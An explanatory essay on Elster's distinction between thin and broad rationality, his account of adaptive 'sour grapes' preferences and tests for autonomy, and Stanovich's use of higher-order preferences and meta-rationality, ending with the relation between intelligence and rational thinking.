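# Thin and broad rationality: Elster's distinction, Stanovich's use of it, and whether intelligence constrains goals

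## What thin and broad rationality mean

Under a thin theory of rationality, a person is rational if their beliefs, desires and actions are consistent with one another, whatever those beliefs and desires are. A broad theory also requires the beliefs and desires themselves to be rational. Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher and political theorist, drew the distinction in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The psychologist Keith Stanovich later used it to argue that people should evaluate their goals as well as pursue them efficiently. The distinction is also relevant to the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.

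### Consistency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a woman who wants a gin and tonic. She believes that the bottle on the table holds gin, so she pours some of it into a glass of tonic water. Her desire determines her end, drinking a gin and tonic, and her belief determines her means, mixing the two liquids. Her action fits her desire and belief exactly, but it is still a terrible idea because the bottle holds petrol.

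Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to one's goals. In Way's example from *Instrumental Rationality*, someone decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for that person to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to take no steps to quit. Epistemic rationality is fitting one's beliefs to the evidence. The woman with the bottle has chosen sensibly given what she believes, but whether she is epistemically rational depends on the evidence she had, such as the label or the smell.

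Elster sets out the thin theory in the opening chapter of his book, *Rationality* (2016 edition), and takes the word "thin" from similar terminology in the political philosopher John Rawls. The theory requires that an agent's beliefs be consistent with each other, that the agent's desires be consistent with each other, and that the action be consistent with the beliefs and desires that are the agent's reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells John Broome's example of a hotel guest who breaks the third requirement. The guest knows that the building is on fire and that the only way out is through the open window. The guest intends to live, yet sits on the windowsill singing until the flames arrive. Nothing is wrong with the guest's beliefs or with wanting to live, but the action does not follow from them.

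Inconsistent desires are harder to spot. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic in 1955 who holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). The dean can also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige is worth more to her than the extra $500. But she prefers C to A, because C pays much more. The dean lets her swap A for C if she pays him $20. For another $20 he swaps C for B, and for a third $20 he swaps B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the swaps as long as her preferences stay the same.

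A cleverer academic who knows all the offers in advance might reason backwards from the last one. She would pay to get from B back to A at the end, so accepting B in the middle means ending up with A and less money. She prefers C to that, so she takes C and stops, and the scheme fails.

Gustafsson answers by rearranging the offers. The dean now begins by asking for a small fee to settle on A at once. If she refuses, he offers her B, and if she refuses that too, she may choose between C and A. At the last step she would choose C. Since she prefers B to C, she would accept B one step earlier. Her opening choice is therefore between B and A minus the fee, and if the fee is small enough, she prefers A minus the fee. So she pays, although she could have kept A for free by refusing every offer. Foresight does not prevent the loss this time, and Gustafsson blames the cycle in her preferences.

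Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, disputes that such cycles are always irrational. He objects that the argument works only on someone who will put a price on every swap, which already assumes more about her preferences than that they are free of cycles. He also thinks that some cycles are defensible. May (1954) had 62 people choose between possible spouses, two at a time, who differed in intelligence, beauty and fortune. Seventeen of them chose in a cycle, which May explained by saying that they had picked whoever won on most counts each time. If X beats Y on intelligence and beauty, Y beats Z on intelligence and fortune, and Z beats X on beauty and fortune, a person who follows that rule prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The rule is reasonable for someone who cannot say how much beauty a given amount of intelligence is worth. Mongin concludes only that such choices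 are rational in one reasonable sense of the word, and he does not claim that avoiding the cycle would be irrational. Even so, his conclusion makes the demand for consistent desires harder to pin down than the dean's story suggests.

The thin test does not assess what the agent desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war. He knows that he can do so only by intending to press a certain button, and he forms that intention. His beliefs are consistent (they are even true), his desires need not conflict, and his action follows from both. He therefore passes the thin test, which the academic with the three contracts fails despite wanting only a good job.

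### Why consistency is not maximising

Economists often say that a rational agent maximises, or picks the best available option. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster distinguishes this from the thin theory of rationality. *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (Mongin, 1991) explains the distinction. An action may count as rational because it is the best way to realise the agent's desire, given the agent's beliefs. On a weaker reading, it need only be *a* way to realise the desire. This allows for what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, in which an agent settles for an option that is good enough.

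Elster also denies that a rational chooser must be trying to maximise something. If someone takes an apple because she prefers it, there is no need to add that she was trying to maximise a sensation in her taste organs.

The mathematics of maximising points the same way. In its usual form, the agent maximises a utility function, a rule *u* that gives each option a number so that *u*(*x*) is at least as great as *u*(*y*) exactly when the agent likes *x* at least as much as *y*. A standard theorem in economics guarantees a continuous function of this kind if the agent's preferences meet three conditions:

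- They are complete: the agent can compare any two options.
- They are transitive: if the agent likes *x* at least as much as *y*, and *y* at least as much as *z*, then the agent likes *x* at least as much as *z*.
- They are continuous: roughly, if the agent strictly prefers *x* to *y*, a small enough change to either option does not reverse the preference.

Elster holds that continuity "cannot be part of rationality". Consider a buyer who ranks cars by safety and looks at price only to break ties. For her, no saving makes up for the slightest loss of safety. If safety and price can both vary smoothly, no utility function can represent her ranking. Each level of safety would need its own stretch of the number line to hold all the possible prices, and no two stretches could overlap. Every stretch contains at least one fraction, but there are more levels of safety than there are fractions.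 Her preferences are still consistent, and Mongin notes that preferences like hers are not classed as irrational in standard economics textbooks. Continuity is assumed there because it is convenient.

Transitivity looks much more like a demand for consistency, but Mongin shows that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a best option to exist. To show that it is not necessary, he borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen. An agent strictly prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, but is indifferent between *x* and *z*. These preferences are not transitive, since transitivity would require the agent to prefer *x* to *z*. Yet every set of these options has a best one. From *x* and *y* it is *x*, from *y* and *z* it is *y*, from *x* and *z* it is either, and from all three it is *x*, because the agent likes neither of the others better than *x*. Transitivity is also not sufficient. Someone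 who always prefers more money to less has transitive preferences, but if she may name any sum, none is best, because she could always name a larger one.

Preferences like those in the three-option example need not be foolish, either. Mongin describes a bather who cannot feel a difference of less than three degrees. He is indifferent between baths at 17°C and 19°C, and between baths at 19°C and 21°C, but he can tell 17°C from 21°C and prefers one of them. The dean's scheme is not certain to work on him, because it needs a strict preference at every step. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, presents this as a general limit of the classic argument, which covers cycles of strict preference but not other failures of transitivity.

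So someone can satisfy the thin theory without maximising anything. The theory is closer to a framework, and Simon's satisficing fits it as well as the economist's maximising does.

### The broad theory

In the broad theory, Elster requires beliefs and desires to be rational in substance as well as consistent. He calls the standard for beliefs "judgment", by which a rational belief rests on the available evidence. The standard for desires is autonomy, which concerns whether the agent came by the desire in the right way.

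In a passage that Mongin quotes, Elster writes that asking for true beliefs is asking too much and asking only for consistent ones is asking too little, so he wants a theory in between. Good judgment falls between the two, as the example of the woman with the bottle illustrates. If the label reads "gin" and a friend has just told her that it is gin, she has judged well even though her belief is false. If the bottle reeks of petrol and she dismisses the smell by telling herself that some gins smell odd, she has judged badly, even though she can keep all her beliefs consistent that way.

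He makes the same argument about desires, though he admits it is more controversial: "the requirement of consistency is too weak, that of ethical goodness too strong." The madman shows why consistency is too weak. But if rational desires had to be good ones, calling a desire irrational would just be another way of calling it wrong, and we would need a complete theory of ethics before we could have a theory of rationality. Elster wants to be able to say that a desire is not autonomous without saying that it is unethical, and vice versa. So even under the broad theory, the madman is not irrational merely because of what he wants. Someone applying the theory would have to ask how he came to want it.

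Elster acknowledges that the standard for desires is harder to define than the standard for beliefs. A belief can be judged by the evidence for it, although explaining what counts as good evidence would require a whole theory of knowledge, which Mongin notes Elster does not provide. Desires have no equivalent of evidence. If a man wants to live by the sea, there is no fact that makes his wish right or wrong. Elster therefore looks at the desire's history, and he compares autonomy with judgment because he has no definition of autonomy.

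Mongin doubts that the middle position is stable. He asks whether Elster, in judging particular cases, is simply doing the theory of the right and the good that he had hoped to avoid. Whether Elster can keep his middle position depends on whether the tests for autonomy can identify badly formed desires without a prior view about which desires are worth having.

### Hume's challenge

Hume gave an older reason to think that no such standard for desires exists. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he rejects the common idea that reason and passion fight for control of a person and that virtue lies in siding with reason. He argues that reason discovers truth and falsehood. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but a passion represents nothing, so it cannot be false or contrary to reason. He therefore says that it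 is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. He allows two exceptions, for a passion that rests on a false belief and for a choice of means that will not achieve the end. Even then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that strictly speaking the belief is unreasonable, not the passion.

Sylvan notes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that people once commonly held that practical rationality is only instrumental rationality, a view often attributed to Hume. Hume may not have held it. Several scholars, including Christine Korsgaard, read him as more radical. On their reading, if only beliefs can be unreasonable, then failing to take the means to one's own ends is not unreasonable either. This is hard to accept, because the guest on the windowsill has no false beliefs, yet it would be strange to find nothing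 irrational in his singing.

Hume's argument is still a problem for the broad theory, because Elster has to identify a fault in some desires that is neither a false belief nor a poor choice of means. He can grant Hume that desires are neither true nor false, but he has to claim that a desire can be faulty because of the process that produced it.

Someone who finds this unconvincing can keep the thin theory, which is attractive partly because economists can put it into mathematics. They represent what an agent can get as a set of options and what the agent wants as a ranking of those options, then work out what the agent will choose. According to Mongin, this spared them from relying on psychology. Some critics thought the theory was empty. The economist T. W. Hutchison argued in 1938 that a theory which explains actions by reasons but never examines those reasons can produce only tautologies.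 Mongin disagrees, because a demand for consistency, though formal, rules out some choices.

The thin theory also lets theorists judge whether someone is rational without relying on their own values. Kant compared a doctor trying to cure a patient with a poisoner trying to kill a victim. If either refuses to take the steps he believes necessary, he is irrational in the same way, whatever anyone ought to want. This makes the theory very useful to an economist studying shoppers or a historian studying people whose values she does not share.

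According to Mongin, this restraint causes a problem when economists use the theory to predict how choices will change as the available options change. The prediction works only if preferences stay the same. If preferences shift, an economist can apply the thin theory once before the shift and again after it, and find the agent consistent both times. Judging whether the shift itself was rational requires the broad theory. That judgment matters especially when the shift produces an adaptive preference, one that has changed, without the agent intending it, to fit what the agent can get.

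## The fox and the grapes: how Elster judges a desire

Elster opens his chapter on "sour grapes" with La Fontaine's version of the fable the expression comes from. A fox nearly dead of hunger sees ripe red grapes at the top of a trellis. It would gladly eat them but cannot reach them, so it says they are too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine asks whether that wasn't better than complaining.

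In economic terms, the fox has two options, eating the grapes or going without. When it can reach the grapes, both options are feasible, and it eats them because it prefers to. When it cannot reach them, going without is the only feasible option, and the fox now prefers that. It passes the thin test in both cases because its preferences at the time are consistent and it takes the feasible option it most prefers.

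Elster finds fault with how the second preference came about. He is concerned with utilitarians who would settle social questions by asking which feasible option best satisfies people's wants. Such a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because it is convinced that it can't have them, so its preference is a poor justification for withholding them. In a preface to Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton adds that if people's wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, and the utilitarian would have no way to choose between policies.

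Holton also points out that the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration. The fox wrongly believes that the grapes are sour, so Elster's standard for beliefs is enough to condemn the fox. Even Hume allowed that passions can rest on false beliefs. To test a standard for desires, we need a fox that knows the grapes are sweet but has stopped wanting them.

### Whether a formal condition is enough

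Mongin notes that theorists can add formal conditions to the thin theory. One such condition, that preferences should not depend on which options are feasible, may already rule out what the fox does. For example, a diner who prefers fish to chicken when steak is off the menu should not start preferring chicken because steak is back on. According to Mongin, some of Elster's examples of adaptive preference violate this condition.

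Whether the fox violates this condition depends on how we state it. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster (2007) lists a version about choices: a rational agent who chooses A from A, B and C will also choose A from A and B. The fox never breaks that rule, because it takes the grapes when it can, and when it can't, it has no choice to make between grapes and no grapes. Only a version about preferences rather than choices applies to the fox.

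That stronger condition also applies to people whom Elster does not want to criticise. A Stoic who has trained herself to want only what she can get has preferences that depend on what is feasible, just as the fox's do. A formal condition might therefore show that a preference changed with the available options, but Elster also needs to know what caused the change.

### Changes that resemble the fox's

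The Stoic does what Elster calls character planning. She has a second-order preference, a preference about what to prefer, and she changes her desires on purpose. Holton describes the fox's change of heart as the work of a blind causal mechanism, or in Elster's word a drive, which operates "behind his back". The Stoic can give her reason for no longer wanting the grapes and could have decided otherwise, whereas the fox made no decision and would probably be embarrassed to hear its real reason.

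Elster thinks this difference should show up in behaviour. As Mongin reports, he expects unintended adaptation to overshoot, so the fox ends up despising the grapes more than it needs to. He also expects it to work by downgrading what is out of reach, whereas a character planner would tend to upgrade what is within reach.

Mongin finds the second observation plausible but hard to express in ordinary utility theory, which has no absolute zero. Suppose grapes start at a utility of 10 and blackberries, which are within reach, at 6. The fox lowers grapes to 2, while the Stoic raises blackberries to 14. Both now put blackberries 4 points ahead. In the theory, only the ranking, or at most the relative size of the gaps, is meaningful, so the two changes look identical. Mongin also objects that Elster gives no test for overshooting.

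Character planning also has limits. In his preface, Elster says that he had earlier been too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their characters. Some states can't be reached by trying to reach them. Insomniacs stay awake by trying to sleep, and the novelist Stendhal could not become natural by trying to be natural. Someone who tries to become a Stoic by reminding herself all day not to want grapes may have the same trouble.

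Precommitment changes a person's options without changing their preferences. Ulysses knows that he will want to steer towards the sirens when he hears them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. He chooses his constraints to suit his current preferences, whereas the fox's constraints shape its preferences. Real cases are often mixed. Mongin discusses a soldier who asks for a posting to the front. Like Ulysses, he has put himself where he cannot easily run away, but once there he may grow indifferent to danger without meaning to, as the fox might. If he also went in the hope of becoming braver, he was planning his character as well, so his later indifference would be poor evidence about whether unintended adaptation overshoots.

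Habit and learning can also make people prefer what they have. Elster's example is a farmer who once worked in the city and goes back to the countryside out of nostalgia. He may have learned from trying both lives that the farm suits him better, or habit may have left him unable to enjoy anything else. He would make the same choice either way, so Elster uses the idea of a divided self to tell the two apart. Mongin considers this idea relevant but sketchy, and at odds with a theory that initially required only consistency.

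Finally, some people want things because they cannot have them. Elster calls such preferences counteradaptive and gives the example of a man who longs for Paris when he is in London and for London when he is in Paris. Mongin objects that this man is not really the fox in reverse, because he is free to leave either city. His options are therefore the same in both, and his preference depends on where he is. The true opposite of the fox is someone who always finds the grass greener on the other side of the fence. The traveller would be a closer match if he missed London only once he could no longer leave Paris.

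### Two tests for autonomy

If an autonomous desire is one the agent acquired in the right way, it would help to be able to recognize one without knowing the full history of the agent's mind. Elster tentatively suggests formal tests for this, and Mongin discusses two of them.

- **The out-of-reach test.** If the best option that someone can get is not the best option overall in her eyes, we may presume that her preferences are autonomous. Someone whose wants had merely adapted would not still be wanting something unavailable.
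- **The no-reversal test.** A change in what is feasible should not turn a strict preference for *x* over *y* into a strict preference for *y* over *x*.

The fox gets no presumption from the out-of-reach test, because it now likes going without grapes best, and that is what it can have. This proves little, since a person who happens to have what she always wanted gets no presumption either. The no-reversal test counts more heavily against the fox, because it strictly preferred eating the grapes and now strictly prefers not to. Yet the fox would pass this test if it had only become indifferent to the grapes, although the same hidden process might have been at work. A person who always wants what he can't have easily passes the out-of-reach test, even though his desires depend on what is out of reach as much as the fox's do.

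Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution. He considers three states: pre-industrial society (*x*), the industrial society that followed (*y*), and an industrial society with a fairer distribution (*z*). Once people have *z* in mind, they think less of *y*. A utilitarian who compares how people felt about their lives before and after industrialisation might therefore conclude that it left them worse off. Elster suggests that their preferences had nevertheless become more autonomous.

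The out-of-reach test supports Elster. The best state people can get is *y*, but they rank *z* highest, so they have not simply resigned themselves to what exists. But as Mongin points out, people in the example also reverse their strict ranking of *x* and *y*, which fails the no-reversal test. The two tests therefore conflict in the case Elster most wants to explain.

Mongin also worries about the rankings the example requires. Consumer theory reasonably assumes that shoppers can rank goods they cannot afford, but here people must rank a fairer society that has never existed, and perhaps say how much better it would be. To compare preferences before and after, Elster also has to give pre-industrial people views about industrial society, as if they had a premonition of it. The utilitarian needs much less information, only how people rated each society while living in it.

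Elster could give up the no-reversal test, which he put forward only tentatively. People who have lived in an industrial society know things about it that their grandparents did not, and if that knowledge changed their ranking, the change was learning and not sour grapes. This reply seems right to me, but it reduces the formal tests to rough evidence. We would still have to investigate how people's preferences changed to find out whether they learned or merely adapted.

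### Objections to Elster's standard

The fox example gives Elster a decent answer to Mongin's suspicion that he relies on a theory of the good after all. Suppose the fox had stopped wanting poisoned bait because the bait was out of reach. The fox would be better off, but it would have lost the desire in the same blind way, and Elster could still say that the change was not autonomous. His verdict therefore doesn't depend on whether grapes are good for foxes. Mongin allows that the contrast between caused and intended adaptation may be enough to explain what autonomy is, although most of the difficulty remains in judging particular cases.

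The Industrial Revolution is a harder case for Elster. Nobody in the example sets out to become dissatisfied, so the contrast between caused and intended change does not explain why the new preferences are an improvement. A critic could reasonably suspect that the new preferences look more autonomous because a fairer society is a good thing to want.

Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, rejects the idea that adjusting one's desires to what is possible is fundamentally incompatible with autonomy and rationality. He traces Elster's conclusion to a defective conception of human experience and rationality, which he also finds in rational choice theory generally. An ordinary case shows the appeal of Sandven's view. A keen climber injures her knee, and over several years comes to care less about mountains and more about her choir. She never planned the change and would not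 have made it with a healthy knee. Her preference is adaptive by Elster's definition, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

Elster could answer that she learned to love singing, as many such people do. But her interest in climbing may just have faded, and then he has to say either that she lacks autonomy or that some unintended adaptation is harmless. The second answer is more believable, but it means a hidden cause is not enough to discredit a desire.

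Another way to defend Elster is to read his standard as one of autonomy, not rationality. The fox would then not be irrational, but its desire would not be fully its own. Holton comes close to this when he writes that in the fox's case "rationality seems not to get a purchase". This reading would also avoid disagreeing with Hume. But it does not fit the book's opening chapter very well, because Elster makes autonomy part of the broad theory of rationality there.

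### Elster's later account

The reading fits *Explaining Social Behavior* better. There, Elster sets three requirements for a rational action. The action must be the best means of satisfying the agent's desires, given her beliefs. Those beliefs must be as well supported as possible by her evidence, and she must have put the right amount of effort into gathering it. None of the requirements concerns the content or origin of her desires. Elster says that someone who prefers A to B only under the influence of emotion or drugs still acts rationally in choosing A.

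He illustrates the point with an imaginary pill that makes future rewards count for more in present decisions. Someone who cares very little about the future would have a better life if she took it, and would be grateful afterwards. Elster argues that she will still refuse it if she is rational. The pill would make her exercise and save money, but she could do both already and doesn't want to. She would accept an aspirin for tomorrow's pain, because she has no other way to be free of it. In the terms of *Sour Grapes*, one could still ask how she came to care so little about the future, but the answer would not affect whether her refusal is rational.

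Elster had not necessarily changed his mind about the fox. The three requirements belong to a theory for explaining behaviour, and he warns in the same book that desires and opportunities are not always independent. He also writes that people want reasons for what they do and do not want to be the plaything of forces acting "behind one's back", the phrase Holton uses for the fox's drive. But he leaves out any requirement that a rational person's desires be autonomous.

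Elster allows that people whose preferences reverse as a reward comes near might rationally take the pill. Suppose a man divides a reward's size by 1 + *k* × the delay in days to get its value to him, and his *k* is 1. He can have a reward of 10 on a certain day or a reward of 30 five days later. Ten days before the smaller reward is due, it is worth about 0.9 to him and the larger one about 1.9, so he plans to wait. When the day comes, the smaller reward is worth 10 and the larger one only 5, so he takes the smaller. A pill that lowered his *k* to 0.3 would raise the larger reward's value on that day to 12, and he would wait as planned. He therefore has the same reason to take the pill in advance that Ulysses had to be tied to the mast.

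## The reluctant smoker: Stanovich on evaluating one's own goals

Stanovich, like Elster, distrusts some desires because of where they came from, but his reasons come from evolutionary biology. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), he borrows the terms "replicator" and "vehicle" from the biologist Richard Dawkins. Replicators are things that copy themselves, such as genes, and vehicles are the bodies that carry them. Genes become more common if they build bodies that are good at passing them on, even when the person gains nothing. Dawkins called humans "lumbering robots" in the service of their genes, but thought that only humans could rebel. Stanovich uses "rebellion" to mean that people can set goals of their own.

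Contraception is an everyday example. Sex is pleasurable because the pleasure led our ancestors to reproduce. Prospect's *what drives the human*, a review of the book, points out that people who use contraception seek the pleasure while preventing reproduction.

People also pick up goals from their culture. Dawkins called an idea that passes from person to person a meme, and some memes spread because they are good at spreading. A chain letter that promises luck to anyone who forwards it can circulate for years without bringing anyone luck. Similarly, a man may have started smoking because his friends thought it looked sophisticated. If he gets better at pursuing his goals, he will find cheaper cigarettes and more places to smoke. He is rational in the thin sense, but his efficiency harms him. Stanovich therefore wants people to criticise their goals as well, which he calls meta-rationality.

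### What the thin theory gains and costs

Stanovich weighs up the thin theory, which he calls "narrow", in *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?*, an essay for Big Questions Online. Its advantage is that taking desires as given lets us find mistakes using precise standards, such as the axioms of utility theory. He describes an experiment about a disease that threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Another group chooses between the same programmes described by the number of deaths, so that either 400 people die for certain or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Most of this group prefer the gamble. A psychologist can say that something has gone wrong without having a view on how much risk is worth taking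 to save lives.

The drawback of the thin theory is that it might have to count Hitler as rational, provided he obeyed the axioms while pursuing what Stanovich calls his "grotesque desires".

Stanovich seems to draw the line between thin and broad rationality in a different place from Elster. *A Plea for Broad Rationality* summarises a passage from *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), by Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak. According to the summary, the thin theory covers both instrumental and epistemic rationality, and the broad theory adds meta-rationality. Stanovich's essay is consistent with this, since it discusses evidence-based belief before it turns to broad theories, which it describes as attempts to evaluate goals and desires. But the essay applies the word "narrow" only to instrumental rationality, so it leaves open whether the thin theory includes epistemic rationality.

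Elster makes basing beliefs on evidence part of the broad theory. The woman who explains away the smell of petrol can therefore pass his thin test, but she would fail the epistemic half of the thin theory in the summary. Both authors leave the evaluation of desires to the broad theory.

### Three levels of preference

To evaluate a goal, a person must be able to think about it without acting on it. Stanovich attributes this ability to what he calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep an imagined situation separate from the real one. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, an interview with the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, he says that decoupling also lets people represent goals they do not currently have and use them to criticise the goals they do have. A smoker can imagine being someone who doesn't want cigarettes and ask whether he would rather be that person.

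The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a creature that never asks such questions a "wanton". It has desires but does not care which desires it has. His examples are babies and nonhuman animals.

*Stanovich on CEV*, an internet forum post, reproduces a passage from Stanovich's *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* about a smoker named John. John prefers smoking to not smoking (a first-order preference), but he would prefer to have the opposite preference (a second-order preference). He therefore lacks what the philosopher Robert Nozick called rational integration, or agreement between first-order and higher-order preferences.

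John can also ask whether his wish to be different matters more to him than his preference for smoking. His answer is a third-order preference. If the wish matters more, he has ratified it. Ratifying it won't stop him wanting cigarettes, but Stanovich expects it to lead him to take steps such as joining a stop-smoking programme, seeing his doctor and staying out of smoky bars.

If smoking matters more, John has rejected his second-order preference. He still wishes he didn't want to smoke, but not enough to do much about it, and over time he may stop wishing it. His preferences would then agree at all three levels, and he would be a contented smoker. In principle there could be further levels, but Stanovich thinks three is a realistic limit for most people.

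Second-order preferences can also come from concern for others. In his essay for Big Questions Online, Stanovich imagines watching a documentary about Pakistani children who miss school because they work sewing footballs. Two weeks later, in a sports shop, he finds himself avoiding the more expensive union-made ball. He now has a conflict he didn't have before the documentary, because he prefers cheaper products but wishes he didn't. He can try to train himself out of the preference, or he can ignore the wish.

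### Why humans can be less consistent than bees

Stanovich gives conflicts like these as one reason why humans are "often less rational than bees in an axiomatic sense". While people struggle to reconcile their preferences, their first-order preferences become less stable and more sensitive to context, so they are more likely to break the axioms of utility theory.

Suppose John buys a packet of cigarettes for $10 after dinner, thinking about how much he would enjoy one. The next morning he reads the warning on the packet and throws it away. That evening he buys another. Like the academic with the three contracts, he keeps paying to end up where he started. A wanton with the same craving would have bought one packet and smoked it. John looks worse on the thin test because he is trying to meet the broad theory's standard.

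Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, disputes the comparison with animals. Some of the evidence for the comparison comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a reward and neither gets anything if the other player refuses. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) devised a version for chimpanzees, who almost always accepted any offer above zero, whereas humans often reject low offers as unfair. This is weak evidence that humans are inconsistent, because someone who cares about fairness as well as money can consistently refuse an unfair offer.

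Zilhão's own objection is that Stanovich assumes natural selection makes animals' choices consistent unless something like human complexity interferes. But natural selection favours fitness, roughly success in passing on genes, and researchers have observed animals with inconsistent preferences that plausibly increase their fitness. A theorist can often redescribe the options so that an animal's choices look consistent, but can do the same for humans. Zilhão concludes that humans don't differ from other animals in this respect.

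His objection counts against the claim that bees do better than people, but it doesn't settle whether inner conflict makes people less consistent. To test that, researchers would need to compare people who have such conflicts with people who don't.

### Higher-order preferences can be mistaken too

Stanovich disagrees with philosophers' tendency to treat a person's highest-order preference as that of the true self, because a higher-order preference can itself be a harmful meme. For example, a woman from a strict sect might love music and wish she didn't. If her highest-order preference always won, she would have to side with the sect. Markets can also influence higher-order preferences. Stanovich observes that when pleasures are cheap and popular, people may decide that what everyone else is doing can't be so bad.

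He therefore gives no level final authority over the others. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to repair a rotten boat at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. The woman might rely on her love of music and her trust in her friends' judgment while she examines what the sect taught her, and later examine her trust in her friends. The method can fail, because whatever she relies on may also be flawed.

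Stanovich does offer some advice on deciding which memes to reject. *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion*, a summary of another interview, lists three rules. People should adopt only memes that reflect reality accurately, avoid any that would stop them adopting others later, and avoid any that resist evaluation. He tells Kaufman that people should be especially sceptical of ideas they acquired as children, before they could reflect on them. If the sect taught the woman as a child that music corrupts the soul and that doubting this is a sin, her wish looks suspect on several counts.

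This advice works best on beliefs. If she had no theory about souls and simply preferred not to love music, she would have nothing to check against reality. Hume's point that a passion represents nothing also applies to second-order desires.

Some philosophers argue that second-order preferences do not override first-order ones. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. On a related view, a second-order preference gives someone a reason to change their preferences or keep them as they are, but has no special authority over other actions. Suppose John will take a pill tomorrow that permanently removes his craving, whatever he does tonight. His wish not to want cigarettes will come true either way, so it gives him no reason to refuse one tonight. His health might give him a reason,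 but wanting to be healthy is a first-order preference.

A higher-order preference can also be the one to drop. In an example from the philosopher A. C. W. Bethel, a man wants a Porsche and wishes he didn't want such things, then decides he should drop the wish because it is spoiling his fun. Stanovich can accept this, since he allows John to reject his second-order preference. But then, when John's preferences conflict across levels, he knows only that something needs attention, and he still has to work out which preference to change.

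### Evaluating goals, or adding levels?

Rational integration therefore looks like another demand for consistency, but across more levels. John can achieve it by giving up cigarettes or by giving up his wish to quit. Rational integration also doesn't deal with Stanovich's own example of Hitler, who was perfectly integrated if he was glad to have the desires he had.

Nozick went further in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), where he proposed 23 constraints on rational preferences. They imply that it is irrational to prefer being dead for no reason, because a person has to be alive to make rational decisions. This restricts the content of a preference, which integration alone doesn't do. But the argument depends on what people need to make choices, so a critic can reply that someone with no other preferences would lose nothing they cared about. It also doesn't show that the contented smoker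 is irrational if he has a reason for accepting a shorter life, such as the pleasure of smoking.

Stanovich can also judge a goal by whether it serves the person or only the genes and memes that produced it. This gives him a reason to criticise the smoker even if the smoker is content. However, this criticism holds only if goals ought to serve the person who has them. Someone might care more about a forest or a scientific discovery than about her own life, and she isn't obviously irrational. Given his football example, Stanovich can't mean narrow self-interest, but if a person's interests include whatever she cares about on reflection, the standard is close to rational integration again.

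*A Plea for Broad Rationality* shows how easily other standards enter judgements of broad rationality. It describes a politician who skilfully uses fear to turn a democracy into a dictatorship. The post calls him broadly irrational because dictatorships are worse for human flourishing and often end terribly for the dictators. The first reason makes "rational" mean "good", which Elster wanted to avoid. A supporter of the thin theory could accept the second, because a man who wants to die peacefully in old age may have chosen a bad means to that end.

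Ordinary judgments of irrationality seem to depend on more than whether someone's attitudes conflict. *The varying rationality of weakness of the will* (2022) reports a study in which 807 people made hypothetical decisions and then rated how rational those decisions were. Their ratings of weak-willed choices, in which someone goes against their own judgment about what is best, depended heavily on what the person intended to do. This is evidence about how people use the word "irrational", not about which goals are irrational.

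Stanovich's method is most useful to someone whose goals already conflict. John can ask what smoking does to his health, his savings and his plans to see his grandchildren grow up, and any of these may give him a reason to quit. He is then evaluating a goal, though he relies on his other goals to do it. If someone's goals all support one another, the method gives them much less reason to revise any of them.

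### Intelligence and rational thinking

Stanovich thinks decoupling takes a lot of mental capacity, and that intelligence tests measure much of it. But he doesn't expect extra capacity to make people much wiser. In *How to Think Rationally about World Problems*, Stanovich (2018) retells a thought experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Baron in which everyone takes a pill and wakes up with a slightly larger working memory. Stanovich predicts that they would still use ineffective medical treatments and make poor financial decisions, but would do so faster.

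Stanovich uses "intelligence" to mean what intelligence tests measure, as Makay (2019) explains in *Book Review*, an assessment of *The Rationality Quotient*. Baron (2018) uses the word more broadly in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, defining intelligence roughly as general traits that help people achieve their rational goals, "whatever these goals might be". He counts rational thinking as part of intelligence, so in his view people who do well on intelligence tests but think irrationally lack part of it.

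Stanovich, West and Toplak built a test battery, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, to measure what intelligence tests leave out. It covers 20 components of rational thinking and four thinking dispositions. In his interview with Kaufman, Stanovich gives these correlations with cognitive ability:

| Components | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning, scientific reasoning, numeracy with probabilities, judging an argument's logic without being swayed by whether its conclusion is believable | .45 to .55 |
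| Avoiding framing effects, anchoring and overconfidence; evaluating informal arguments | .25 to .35 |
| Avoiding inconsistent preferences; weighing present against future rewards | Fairly low |

If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .5 means that about a third of people with above-average ability score below average on the component. The share is about two-fifths at a correlation of .3, and half if there is no correlation.

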